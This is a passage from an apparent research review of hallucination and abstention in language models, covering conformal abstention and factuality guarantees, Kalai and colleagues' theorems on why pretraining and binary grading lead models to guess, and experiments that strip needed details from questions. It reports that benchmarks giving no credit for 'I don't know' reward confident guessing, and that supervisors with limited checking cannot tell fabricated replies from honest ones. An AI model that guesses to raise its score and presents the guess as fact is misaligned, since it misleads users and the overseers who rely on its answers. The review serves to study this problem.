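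In a test of the method on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the target was a selective risk of 1%, with a 0.1% allowed chance of missing it. On new pictures, the classifier answered 79% of the time, and 0.9% of its answers were wrong.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods also use a calibration set, but their guarantees are based on the rank of a new question among the calibration questions. They require the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one source are exchangeable.

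Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply the idea to the choice between answering and abstaining. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 5%, one version of their procedure runs as follows:

1. For each question, sample several replies from the model and ask the model which of them match.
2. Take the reply with the most matches as the answer, and the number of matches as its score.
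3. For each possible cutoff, count the questions whose score reaches the cutoff but whose answer is wrong.
4. Choose the lowest cutoff for which this count plus 1, divided by 100, is at most 5%. The count can therefore be at most 4.
5. Answer a new question if its score reaches the cutoff, and abstain otherwise.

The extra 1 in step 4 allows for the possibility that the new question will be an error.

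This procedure keeps the probability that the system answers *and* is wrong at or below 5%. It does not limit selective risk, so a system that answers only 20% of questions could get a quarter of those wrong, or 5% of all questions, and still meet the target. The guarantee holds on average over random calibration sets and new questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability for the particular calibration set drawn, but these need a wider safety margin.

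Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among replies cannot reveal an error the model makes with complete confidence. If a model always assumes that a dog weighs 20 kg, all its sampled answers will be "100 mg". The guarantee still holds because such errors are counted in the calibration set, but the system may have to abstain on many good answers to keep the total number of errors down.

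The procedure also counts a lucky guess as a correct answer, so it limits errors but not unsupported answers. To target unsupported answers, a developer would need to know whether the context was sufficient. Joren and colleagues use a label for sufficiency as an input to the decision to abstain.

### Conformal factuality

A long reply may contain both good and bad claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, their method has these steps:

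1. Split the model's reply to each calibration question into separate claims, and score the model's confidence in each claim.
2. Check each claim against a reference, such as the relevant Wikipedia pages.
3. For each reply, find the lowest cutoff at which all the claims that remain are supported, and stay so at every higher cutoff.
4. Sort these 99 cutoffs and take the 90th lowest.
5. Delete every claim in a new reply whose score is below this cutoff.

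The new reply also has a lowest safe cutoff, which is unknown. Under exchangeability, this cutoff is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen cutoff, in which case every remaining claim is supported.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4. It raised the share of replies with no unsupported claims from 30% to 80% on requests for short biographies, and from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Most of the individual claims remained in the replies.

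"Supported" here means supported by the reference, which can be much broader than the user's context. The method can delete a claim about the dog's weight, but it cannot supply the weight or replace a guess with a formula. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims instead for a set of sampled answers that includes at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. "50 mg or 150 mg" would qualify if either dose were right, but the owner would still have to choose between them.

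### Averages and individual questions

These calibration guarantees apply to a population of questions as a whole. If 90% of the questions are easy and the system answers 1% of them wrongly, while the other 10% leave out a detail and it answers 41% of those wrongly, the overall error rate is 5%. The system meets a 5% target, but the guarantee offers little protection to the people whose questions left out a detail.

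A guarantee for each individual question would be much more useful, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes an earlier proof for prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the true one. The proof shows that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees a fixed success rate for every input, whatever the distribution, must return a trivial set. This is because no calibration case is exactly like the new one, and without an assumption that similar cases behave similarly, the calibration set carries no information about it.

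Guarantees for groups lie between these extremes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how Cherian and colleagues extended conformal factuality to hold across different subgroups of prompts. This could help if someone can define the vulnerable group in advance, for instance as medical questions that omit a weight, though the guarantee is still an average within that group.

### When the questions change

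Calibration guarantees can fail if new questions or replies differ from the calibration set. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). They chose a cutoff using claims that GPT-4 had written and applied it to replies from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of replies containing only true claims could fall below the target, most clearly on competition mathematics.

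In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in the new replies with plausible false ones. As the proportion of false claims rose, factuality dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but left many more replies empty. The developer would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

A system can instead keep adjusting as it runs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that learns from partial feedback, even if an opponent chooses that feedback. After T rounds, its guaranteed bound on selective risk is within a margin proportional to 1/√T of the target, so four times as many rounds halve the margin. The method doesn't require a fixed population of questions, but it does need feedback on its replies, and an owner who gives the wrong dose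 may never report it.

### Why always abstaining often passes

A system that never answers never gives a wrong answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that such a policy has zero loss under their measure, and Mohri and Hashimoto's definition counts an empty reply as correct. The guarantees differ in whether they rule this out:

| Method | What it limits | Does always abstaining satisfy the limit? |
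|---|---|---|
| Answering only when all remaining rules agree | Errors, to zero | Yes |
| "Knows what it knows" | Errors and the number of "I don't know" replies | No, if there are enough questions |
| Testing a fixed cutoff | Selective risk | No, because the test needs answers to count |
| Conformal abstention | The chance of answering and being wrong | Yes |
| Conformal factuality | The chance of keeping an unsupported claim | Yes |

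With a fixed cutoff, abstaining too often weakens the guarantee. If the model answers only five calibration questions, all correctly, the 95% upper bound on its selective risk is 45%.

Empty replies are common in practice. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied conformal factuality to systems that search repeatedly for documents before replying. At a 95% target on Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty reply to only 17% of questions. Of those replies, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% before filtering. Counting the empty replies as supported brings the overall figure to about 98%. On TriviaQA, 51% of replies were non-empty, and 96% of those were fully supported.

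For these figures, Rehman and Yeh repeatedly split 60 questions per dataset into calibration and test halves and had each model check its own claims. The difference between the overall and non-empty figures also appears in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which reports cases where only 78% and 72% of the non-empty replies were fully supported.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose separately reporting the share of non-empty replies and the factuality of those replies. They also measure whether a filtered reply still contains enough correct information to work out the answer. A reply about the dog that kept only "prednisone is a steroid" would be non-empty and true but would fail this test.

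Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to guarantee accuracy while requiring the system to answer a chosen share of questions. They set the cutoff to meet that share, then derive a lower bound on the chance that an answer the system gives is right. The bound is the model's accuracy on the calibration set, multiplied by the share of correct answers that pass the cutoff and divided by the share of all questions that pass. If 60% of the model's answers are correct, 75% of the correct ones pass and half of all questions pass, then 90% of the answers the system gives are right.

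The part of the guarantee about how often the system answers follows from standard conformal reasoning. The part about correctness is less secure, because the proof treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's exact accuracy. If 600 of 1,000 calibration answers are correct, the true rate could easily be 57%, which would lower the 90% in the example to about 86%. In the paper's test with the small model Gemma-3-4B, the observed rates stayed above the bounds. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers its method gave were correct.

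Requiring a system to answer can force it to guess, which abstaining was meant to prevent. If every question in the population lacked a needed detail, a system set to answer half of them would have to guess every time it answered.

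## Theorems about how language models are trained and graded

A chatbot may guess even when it isn't required to answer a set share of questions. Kalai and colleagues trace this guessing to two stages of the chatbot's development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that a model that does this well will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Later training should remove these falsehoods, but developers compare models on tests where guessing raises the expected score.

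### Every language model is also a classifier

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never produces a falsehood, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free text. Both imitate the source of that text poorly, because the source contains far more than "I don't know" and more than any finite sample of it. A proof that pretrained models err therefore has to use the fact that pretraining makes them good imitators.

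Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. A pretrained model has some probability of producing each statement, and this is enough to turn it into a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the statements in its test come from the same source as the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random. The model's error rate as a writer then has a lower bound:

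error rate ≥ 2 × m − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model produces is an error, and m is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the statements the classifier accepts in the model's output and in the source.

Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the true one is not in the model's training data. The model therefore gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid statements incorrectly, so m is 50%. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 100% minus 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

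The proof treats statements above and below the cutoff separately. Each error above the cutoff adds more than 1/E to the model's error rate but only 1/(2E) to m, so the error rate there is at least twice m. Below the cutoff, the classifier's only mistakes are valid statements to which the model assigns low probability. These receive at most V/E of the model's total probability. If they are common in the source and δ is small, the model must still assign statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as the source does, and the share that doesn't go to valid statements goes to errors.

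### Why the bound needs calibration

The term δ measures calibration in a weak sense. It is zero whenever the model assigns the right total probability to the accepted statements, even if its probability for each one is badly wrong. For example, δ is zero for a model that has learned nothing and assigns every statement the same probability.

Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because it adjusts the model to make the training text as probable as possible. If the accepted statements had too little total probability, training could make the text more probable by multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and shrinking the rest to compensate. A model that can make this simple adjustment will therefore have made it by the end of training. The OpenAI preprint reproduces measurements on multiple-choice questions in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated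 after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred replies.

A large δ is necessary but not sufficient for a model to make no errors. If the model always gives the unknown birthday as September 10, δ is 100% and the bound falls to zero, yet the guess is almost certainly wrong. If it always replies "I don't know", it makes no errors, and δ is again large because the source usually states the date.

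Kalai and colleagues conclude that models should be poorly calibrated after their later training. They measure calibration against the training text, so a model can be poorly calibrated in this sense and still judge perfectly how likely its answers are to be correct. For example, a model that judged this accurately and answered only when it was at least 90% sure would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text.

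Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid falsehoods just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. If the data are all true, a model that never innovates makes no false statements. They prove that one that does innovate will very probably produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. They assume that truths are rare among plausible statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

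### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't predict a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the number of facts that appear exactly once in training. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and that the training text gives either this answer or "I don't know".

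Let N be the number of training examples and s the number of questions that the examples answer exactly once, divided by N. Let E now be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how much the text left out. A model can memorize these facts, so they are not the ones it gets wrong. If one example is removed at random, the chance that no remaining example states its fact is about s. A new example from the same source therefore has about the same chance of stating a fact the model has not seen. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

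The rest of the proof uses a trick described in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues. If training never revealed the answer to a question, the finished model doesn't depend on that answer, so we can treat the answer as drawn after training ends. The classifier then does no better than a coin toss on that question. So m is at least about half of s, which means 2m is at least about s.

Suppose 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once. With 364 wrong dates for each person, 2/E takes off about half a percentage point. The next term takes off 11.8 points at a million examples, but only half a point at a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorizes every answer it sees and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the other questions, and they prove an upper limit on its error rate:

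| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any method, before subtracting δ | Maximum error rate of the memorizing method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No guarantee | 24% |
| 1 million | 8% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 20% |

At a billion examples the two limits are almost equal, so there is little room to improve the bound for calibrated models. The preprint and the *Nature* version give the same constants. The 35 is 6 × ln 300, or about 34.2, rounded up. The common summary that models should hallucinate on at least 20% of such birthdays omits the correction terms, including δ.

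Facts that everyone repeats give a value of s near zero, which makes the bound uninformative. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear in many places, such as personal pages, publication servers and reference lists, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the model represents these facts poorly, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

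Their example of a poor model is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the model makes the same prediction for both, and its error rate across the two is at least 50%. The pronoun at the start of the sentence determines the right answer, but the model cannot use words that far back.

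Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on even simpler models, which predict each word from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 statements about films, varying how often each fact was repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which helps explain why the errors stopped well short of 100%. In further tests, some on fine-tuned language models, they made the models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. These results support the direction of the theory, but the exact relationship varied too much between models and datasets to be used as a formula.

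### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this rule:

1. Abstaining certainly earns 0.
2. At least one of the plausible definite replies earns 1, though the model may not know which.
3. The model's probabilities that each of these replies is correct must therefore add up to at least 1.
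4. There are finitely many replies, so at least one has a probability above zero. Its expected score is also above zero, which is better than abstaining.

This is the earlier threshold formula with no penalty for errors. It holds however weak the evidence is, and it also applies to a model that can search the web when the search doesn't settle the question. The proof would not apply to a test that gave a point for asking the dog's weight.

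Accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates, as results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer added a point and each error subtracted a point, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

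To find out how common this kind of scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. An unhelpful reply such as "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points there, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

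Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards belongs to a larger collection that includes some tests where "I don't know" is correct. Most of the nine ask questions that contain everything needed to answer them, such as mathematics problems, so they reward guessing by models that lack ability. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods with these scores in mind, and that this leads models to guess more generally. That is plausible, but the proof establishes only which reply earns the most points. Showing that grading changes how models treat questions with missing details requires an experiment.

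### Where underspecified questions fit

The theory of pretraining assumes that a question and a reply together determine whether the reply is an error. OpenAI's preprint acknowledges that this excludes some ambiguous questions. In its example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about cellphones. The reply is wrong only because of what the user meant, which the exchange doesn't state. The dog's dose is the same kind of case. The preprint suggests adding "hidden context" to the theory as future work.

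The bound on pretrained models therefore gives no error rate for underspecified questions. The proof about grading covers them because it allows for any uncertainty about which replies the grader will accept, including uncertainty about what the user meant. If a test's author had a 20 kg dog in mind and accepted only "100 mg", a model would maximize its expected score by naming the most likely dose.

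A careful reader can check whether a document contains the answer to a question, and a model could learn to do so from examples, much as it learns grammar. The bound for facts that appear only once in the training data concerns answers that follow no pattern, so it gives no reason to expect errors in recognizing that a document is incomplete.

Kalai and colleagues also simplify by counting a long reply with one false detail as an error, the same as a reply that is false throughout. They classify replies only as correct answers, errors or abstentions, although a model can also hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

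### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. They assume a "ground truth" that gives the one correct output for every input, and define a model as hallucinating if it fails to match this truth on even one input, however much training it has had.

The proof uses diagonalization. With three models and three questions, for example, we choose a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's reply, and do the same for question 2 with model 2 and question 3 with model 3. Each model is then wrong about at least one question. The method also works for an infinite list of models, and a small change makes each of them wrong about infinitely many questions.

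The proof defines the truth so that it contradicts the models. It therefore shows that every model would err under some possible truth, but not that the actual truth is one of these. Xu and colleagues nevertheless infer that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, on the grounds that their formal world is part of it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination-free models are "mathematically impossible".

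This result depends partly on missing information. No finite number of examples determines an arbitrary function, so the answer to the next question is open, like the dog's dose. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge, for instance from a database. But some of their examples of difficult tasks lack no information. A request to list every string of length n made from two letters fully determines the answer, but the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so the list eventually becomes too long for any fast model to finish.

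According to OpenAI's preprint, hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no further training. As a counterexample to the claim that they are always inevitable, it describes a system that never states a falsehood. The system uses a fixed database to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

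Much of this disagreement is about how to define hallucination. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. In discussing their results, though, they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that any model that answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong in some possible world. Such a model could still be right in the actual world.

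Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how much of the computability argument still holds when a model may abstain. The example is a set of axioms for arithmetic, which prove some sentences and refute others. No program that always answers can say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if any answer is allowed for the rest. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some sentences that the axioms settle. A search through all possible proofs would eventually settle each of these sentences, but the program cannot tell when to stop searching. The axioms contain the necessary information, so the obstacle is computation. This obstacle disappears for simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

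Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. They prove that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still have an arbitrarily low probability of error. Suppose half of the questions a model receives have one character, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions are longer than 20 characters, but together they make up less than one in a million of the questions the model receives.

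Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program that memorizes training examples. With enough data, the program will have seen almost every question short enough to be common. The amount of data needed is enormous, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues say that the program is a device for the proof. They assume that the training questions come from the same source as the users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable.

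This result is consistent with the bound for once-seen facts. With that much data, almost nothing common appears only once, so s is close to zero and the bound is negligible. The result also doesn't show that data can fill in missing details, because Suzuki and colleagues accept a statement that nobody can settle the question as the reply to an unanswerable one. In the dog example, the program could memorize the dose formula.

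### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, trace the problem to what people can observe. They imagine someone asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model must report the conclusion if the study exists (world A) and abstain if it doesn't (world B).

Their first theorem applies the reasoning behind Xu and Guan's Proposition 1 to a model that sees only the question. If honesty means doing the right thing at least 90% of the time, the model would have to report the conclusion with at least 90% probability and also abstain with at least 90% probability, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any standard above 50%.

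A model that can search for documents might distinguish the two worlds, so Mason and Anand's second theorem concerns training. A supervisor rewards the model's replies but can do only a limited amount of checking. If a plausible reply about the study needs more checking than that, the supervisor sees the same text in both worlds and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that training cannot teach the model to give this reply in world A and abstain in world B. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

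Computer-checked proofs support these results, but Mason and Anand acknowledge that it is an open question whether their definitions fit real systems. In several respects, the definitions do not fit. A model depends on its training text, and a world in which Dr. Yamamoto had published would usually have produced different text and therefore a different model. The first theorem assumes the same model in both worlds, so it applies only when the training text would have been the same in each.

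That can happen with private facts. Someone might ask what their sister named her cat, when the sister may not have a cat. An honest model would say that it doesn't know. Mason and Anand's definition counts this response as a failure if the cat exists, because the definition depends on whether an answer exists, not on whether the model has access to it.

Their definition also allows only a definite answer or an abstention, which leaves out hedged and conditional replies. "I can't confirm that this study exists" is accurate whether or not the study exists, just as the formula for the dog's dose is correct whatever she weighs.

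The second theorem does not account for what a model can learn elsewhere. The documents the model finds may differ between the worlds even if the rewards don't, and a supervisor can reward careful use of documents on questions that are easy to check. The model may then apply the same habit to the study. Mason and Anand say that the limited supervisor represents checks on a finished model, and that people preparing training data may have much more time, so it is unclear how far a theorem about learning from that supervisor applies to real training.

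The experiments used four small models and 200 questions. Half had known answers, and half were unanswerable, such as questions about invented people, fictional diseases or future events. The experiments measured how well various signals separated good replies from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so it was usually higher when the model was making something up.

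Token entropy was a better signal. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it scored 0.757, compared with 0.63 for reply length. On five other models, some much larger, entropy scored between 0.65 and 0.88.

Mason and Anand then used these signals to decide which replies to check, and replaced any fabrications they found with abstentions. Without checks, 75.8% of replies were acceptable. Checking a random 30% of replies would raise this to about 83% on average. Checking the same number chosen by length raised it to 87.6%, and choosing them by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

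These measurements do not test the theorems, since none of the questions was asked in two different worlds. If anything, they support the objection about training. Entropy could help separate real people from invented ones because the training text had given the model some information about who exists.

Low entropy also doesn't always indicate a supported answer. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, perhaps because a model can produce the format fluently without recalling any details. A firm "I don't know" has low entropy too, so entropy becomes less useful as models learn to abstain.

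## Experiments that remove needed information from a question

Mason and Anand's unanswerable questions had no known answer, but they also differed from the answerable ones in subject and wording. Any of these differences could explain why a model replied differently. To isolate the effect of missing information, researchers can ask the same question twice, once in full and once without a detail the answer depends on.

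Suppose an owner says her dog weighs 20 kg, and a model correctly calculates a dose of 100 mg. If the model also answers "100 mg" when she leaves out the weight, neither weak arithmetic nor ignorance of the drug can explain that answer.

Pairing each question with a version that lacks needed information also controls for the difficulty of the subject. People who leave out details may also ask about more obscure subjects, on which models make more mistakes anyway. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, cite an analysis of 369,837 real queries that linked underspecification to more hallucination. They point out that such a study can't measure how many of the errors came from the missing details.

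### Factual questions without their subject

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions from existing tests and removed the main person or thing each one was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same. In May 2026 they tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on both versions: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b and two generations of Gemma (3 and 4). They registered their predictions and analysis plan before scoring any replies, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

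| Reply | Full question | Reduced question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for the detail, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

All five models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer on 31.7% to 35.9% of the reduced questions, and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% on full questions to 52.0% on reduced ones. Gemma 3's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

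These error rates cover slightly different sets of questions because the models declined to answer some of the reduced ones. A stricter comparison uses only the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. The model was right only on the full question in 97 of these cases, and right only on the reduced question in 20. Removing the detail therefore caused a net loss of 77 correct answers, or 16 percentage points, which is slightly more than the overall rates suggest.

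The main registered prediction was less informative because it compared full questions on general knowledge with reduced questions on specialist subjects. The error rates were 28.9% and 67.2%, but part of this gap comes from the difference in subject, since specialist questions produced about 23 points more errors overall.

The wording of the answers gave users little warning. Across full and reduced questions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might", though some of these had a weaker qualifier such as "likely", which the raters grouped with plain statements. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to reduced questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A search for typical phrases found that only 27 of the 471 answers to reduced questions stated an assumption or mentioned missing information.

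Some of the reduced questions still hinted at the answer. A model that has to name a chief's tribe can guess a famous one and will sometimes be right. Nearly half of the answers to reduced questions were correct, which would be surprising if the questions had contained no hints. Hints make guesses more accurate, so removing the information more completely would probably have raised the error rate above 52.0%. But if a reduced question still pointed clearly to one answer, a model could reasonably give that answer, so the share of unsupported answers may be lower than it looks.

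Another 14 questions referred to multiple-choice options that no model was given, so even their full versions lacked information. When these questions are excluded, the error rate rises by a similar amount, from 34.1% to 48.8%.

The figure of 33.7% depends on a late correction. Under the registered rules, a reply that only asked for the missing detail was an abstention, but the two raters had marked most such replies as wrong answers. They agreed on 92.5% of the factual replies that both had scored, partly because they shared this mistake. Before the analysis, Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI system and relabelled 247 as abstentions, including 238 replies to reduced questions. The only other abstention on a reduced question was a reply that reached the length limit without producing any text. Without the relabelling, the study would have recorded almost no requests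 for clarification and an error rate of roughly two thirds. The correction follows the registered rules, and the published data include the original label of every reply that changed.

Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off in the two Gemma models and used the lowest available reasoning setting in the other three, so their results describe replies made with little or no reasoning. The same models might do better or worse with more. They also told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged the models from asking questions.

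### One puzzle with two questions

Xu and Guan avoid leftover hints by testing models on invented languages, where a program can check exactly what the evidence settles. They keep the evidence fixed and change the question instead of removing a detail. In the puzzle about "helu", the dictionary entries reveal three of the language's eight features. Depending on those three, a logical rule fixes either the meaning of "helu" or the word order, but not both. Here it fixes the meaning, so "helu" means fox in all 16 languages that fit the evidence. Those languages split 8 to 8 on word order, so the evidence leaves it open.

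The correct replies are therefore "fox" to the question about "helu" and an abstention to the question about word order. If the dictionary had said that "reze" means bear instead of dog, all 16 languages would put the verb first, and "helu" could mean fox or owl. So a model can't succeed by learning that questions about words are answerable and questions about grammar are not.

The full test has 12,288 prompts, half of them answerable. Each prompt explains the whole procedure, including when to abstain. A simple program that reads only the prompts gets every one right, so each prompt contains everything a model needs to either answer correctly or abstain.

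To measure whether a model distinguishes the two cases, Xu and Guan use what they call the decision signal:

decision signal = share of settled questions answered − share of unsettled questions answered

A perfect model scores 1, while one that always answers, always abstains or tosses a coin scores 0. The measure is useful because a high abstention rate can look like good judgement when a test contains only unanswerable questions.

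Xu and Guan first tested eight fairly small models, which had to give their decision and answer without writing out their reasoning. Four produced too many badly formatted replies to judge. The other four were versions of Qwen2.5. The table shows results for three of the Qwen2.5 models and for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which Xu and Guan tested with and without written reasoning. The larger model's percentages are approximate because they were calculated from its other scores.

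| Model | Settled questions answered | Unsettled questions answered | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no written reasoning | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no written reasoning | 44.3% | 45.3% | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no written reasoning | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-235B, no written reasoning | 35% | 36% | −0.005 |
| Qwen3-235B, with written reasoning | 73% | 30% | 0.431 |

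Qwen2.5-32B abstained on 97.5% of unsettled questions but almost as often on settled ones, so its result on unsettled questions alone would be misleading. The smaller models differed mainly in how often they answered, and hardly at all in how well they chose which questions to answer.

When the four Qwen2.5 models answered a question that the puzzle settled, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They could not solve the puzzle at all under these conditions, so they could not tell which questions it settled. Their results therefore do not show a special weakness in noticing missing information.

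With written reasoning, Qwen3-235B used an average of 5,427 tokens per reply, compared with 13 without it. It got 87.8% of its answers to settled questions right, but it also answered about three in ten of the unsettled ones. It made the correct decision on both questions of a pair 52% of the time, barely more than the 51% expected if its two decisions were unrelated. Xu and Guan also grouped the prompts into 192 sets of eight. The model solved all eight prompts in 11 sets with written reasoning and in none without it.

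Since the model was otherwise the same, the written reasoning must have caused the improvement. It did not help every model, and the small Qwen3-1.7B wrote 3,868 tokens per reply but reached a decision signal of only 0.029. When Xu and Guan gave Qwen2.5-32B room to write out its working, it answered 84.5% of the settled questions instead of 2.5%, but its decision signal was still only 0.009, so the extra text made it answer more often but not more selectively.

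With an artificial language, the labels require no human judgement, and a model cannot remember the meaning of an invented word from its training. But unlike ordinary questions, each prompt lists every possibility and tells the model when to abstain, and all the puzzles rely on the same kind of switch. Xu and Guan therefore make no claim about underspecified questions in general.

The models that Sadi and colleagues tested did much better on the same measure. Even with little or no reasoning, they answered 98.3% of the full questions and 66.3% of the reduced ones, a decision signal of 0.32. A reader can see at once that a name is missing from "this chief", but finding the gap in an invented language takes several steps of logic.

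### Mathematics problems with a premise removed

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested problems with missing information at varying levels of difficulty. They deleted one premise from each of 582 school word problems from the GSM8K collection and 58 competition problems, choosing premises without which the problem no longer had exactly one answer. They also made 300 absurd problems by attaching the wrong question to a story. For example, a story about Paco's cookies ends with a question about how many pencils "she" has.

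Models abstained more often when the missing information was easier to notice. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of the absurd problems, 46.9% of the school problems and 15.4% of the competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3%, 16.5% and 3.8%, respectively.

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that its developers trained it to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Such models tended to write much more when a premise was missing, as the results on the school problems show:

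| Model | Average tokens, complete problem | Average tokens, premise removed | Abstained when premise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
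| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

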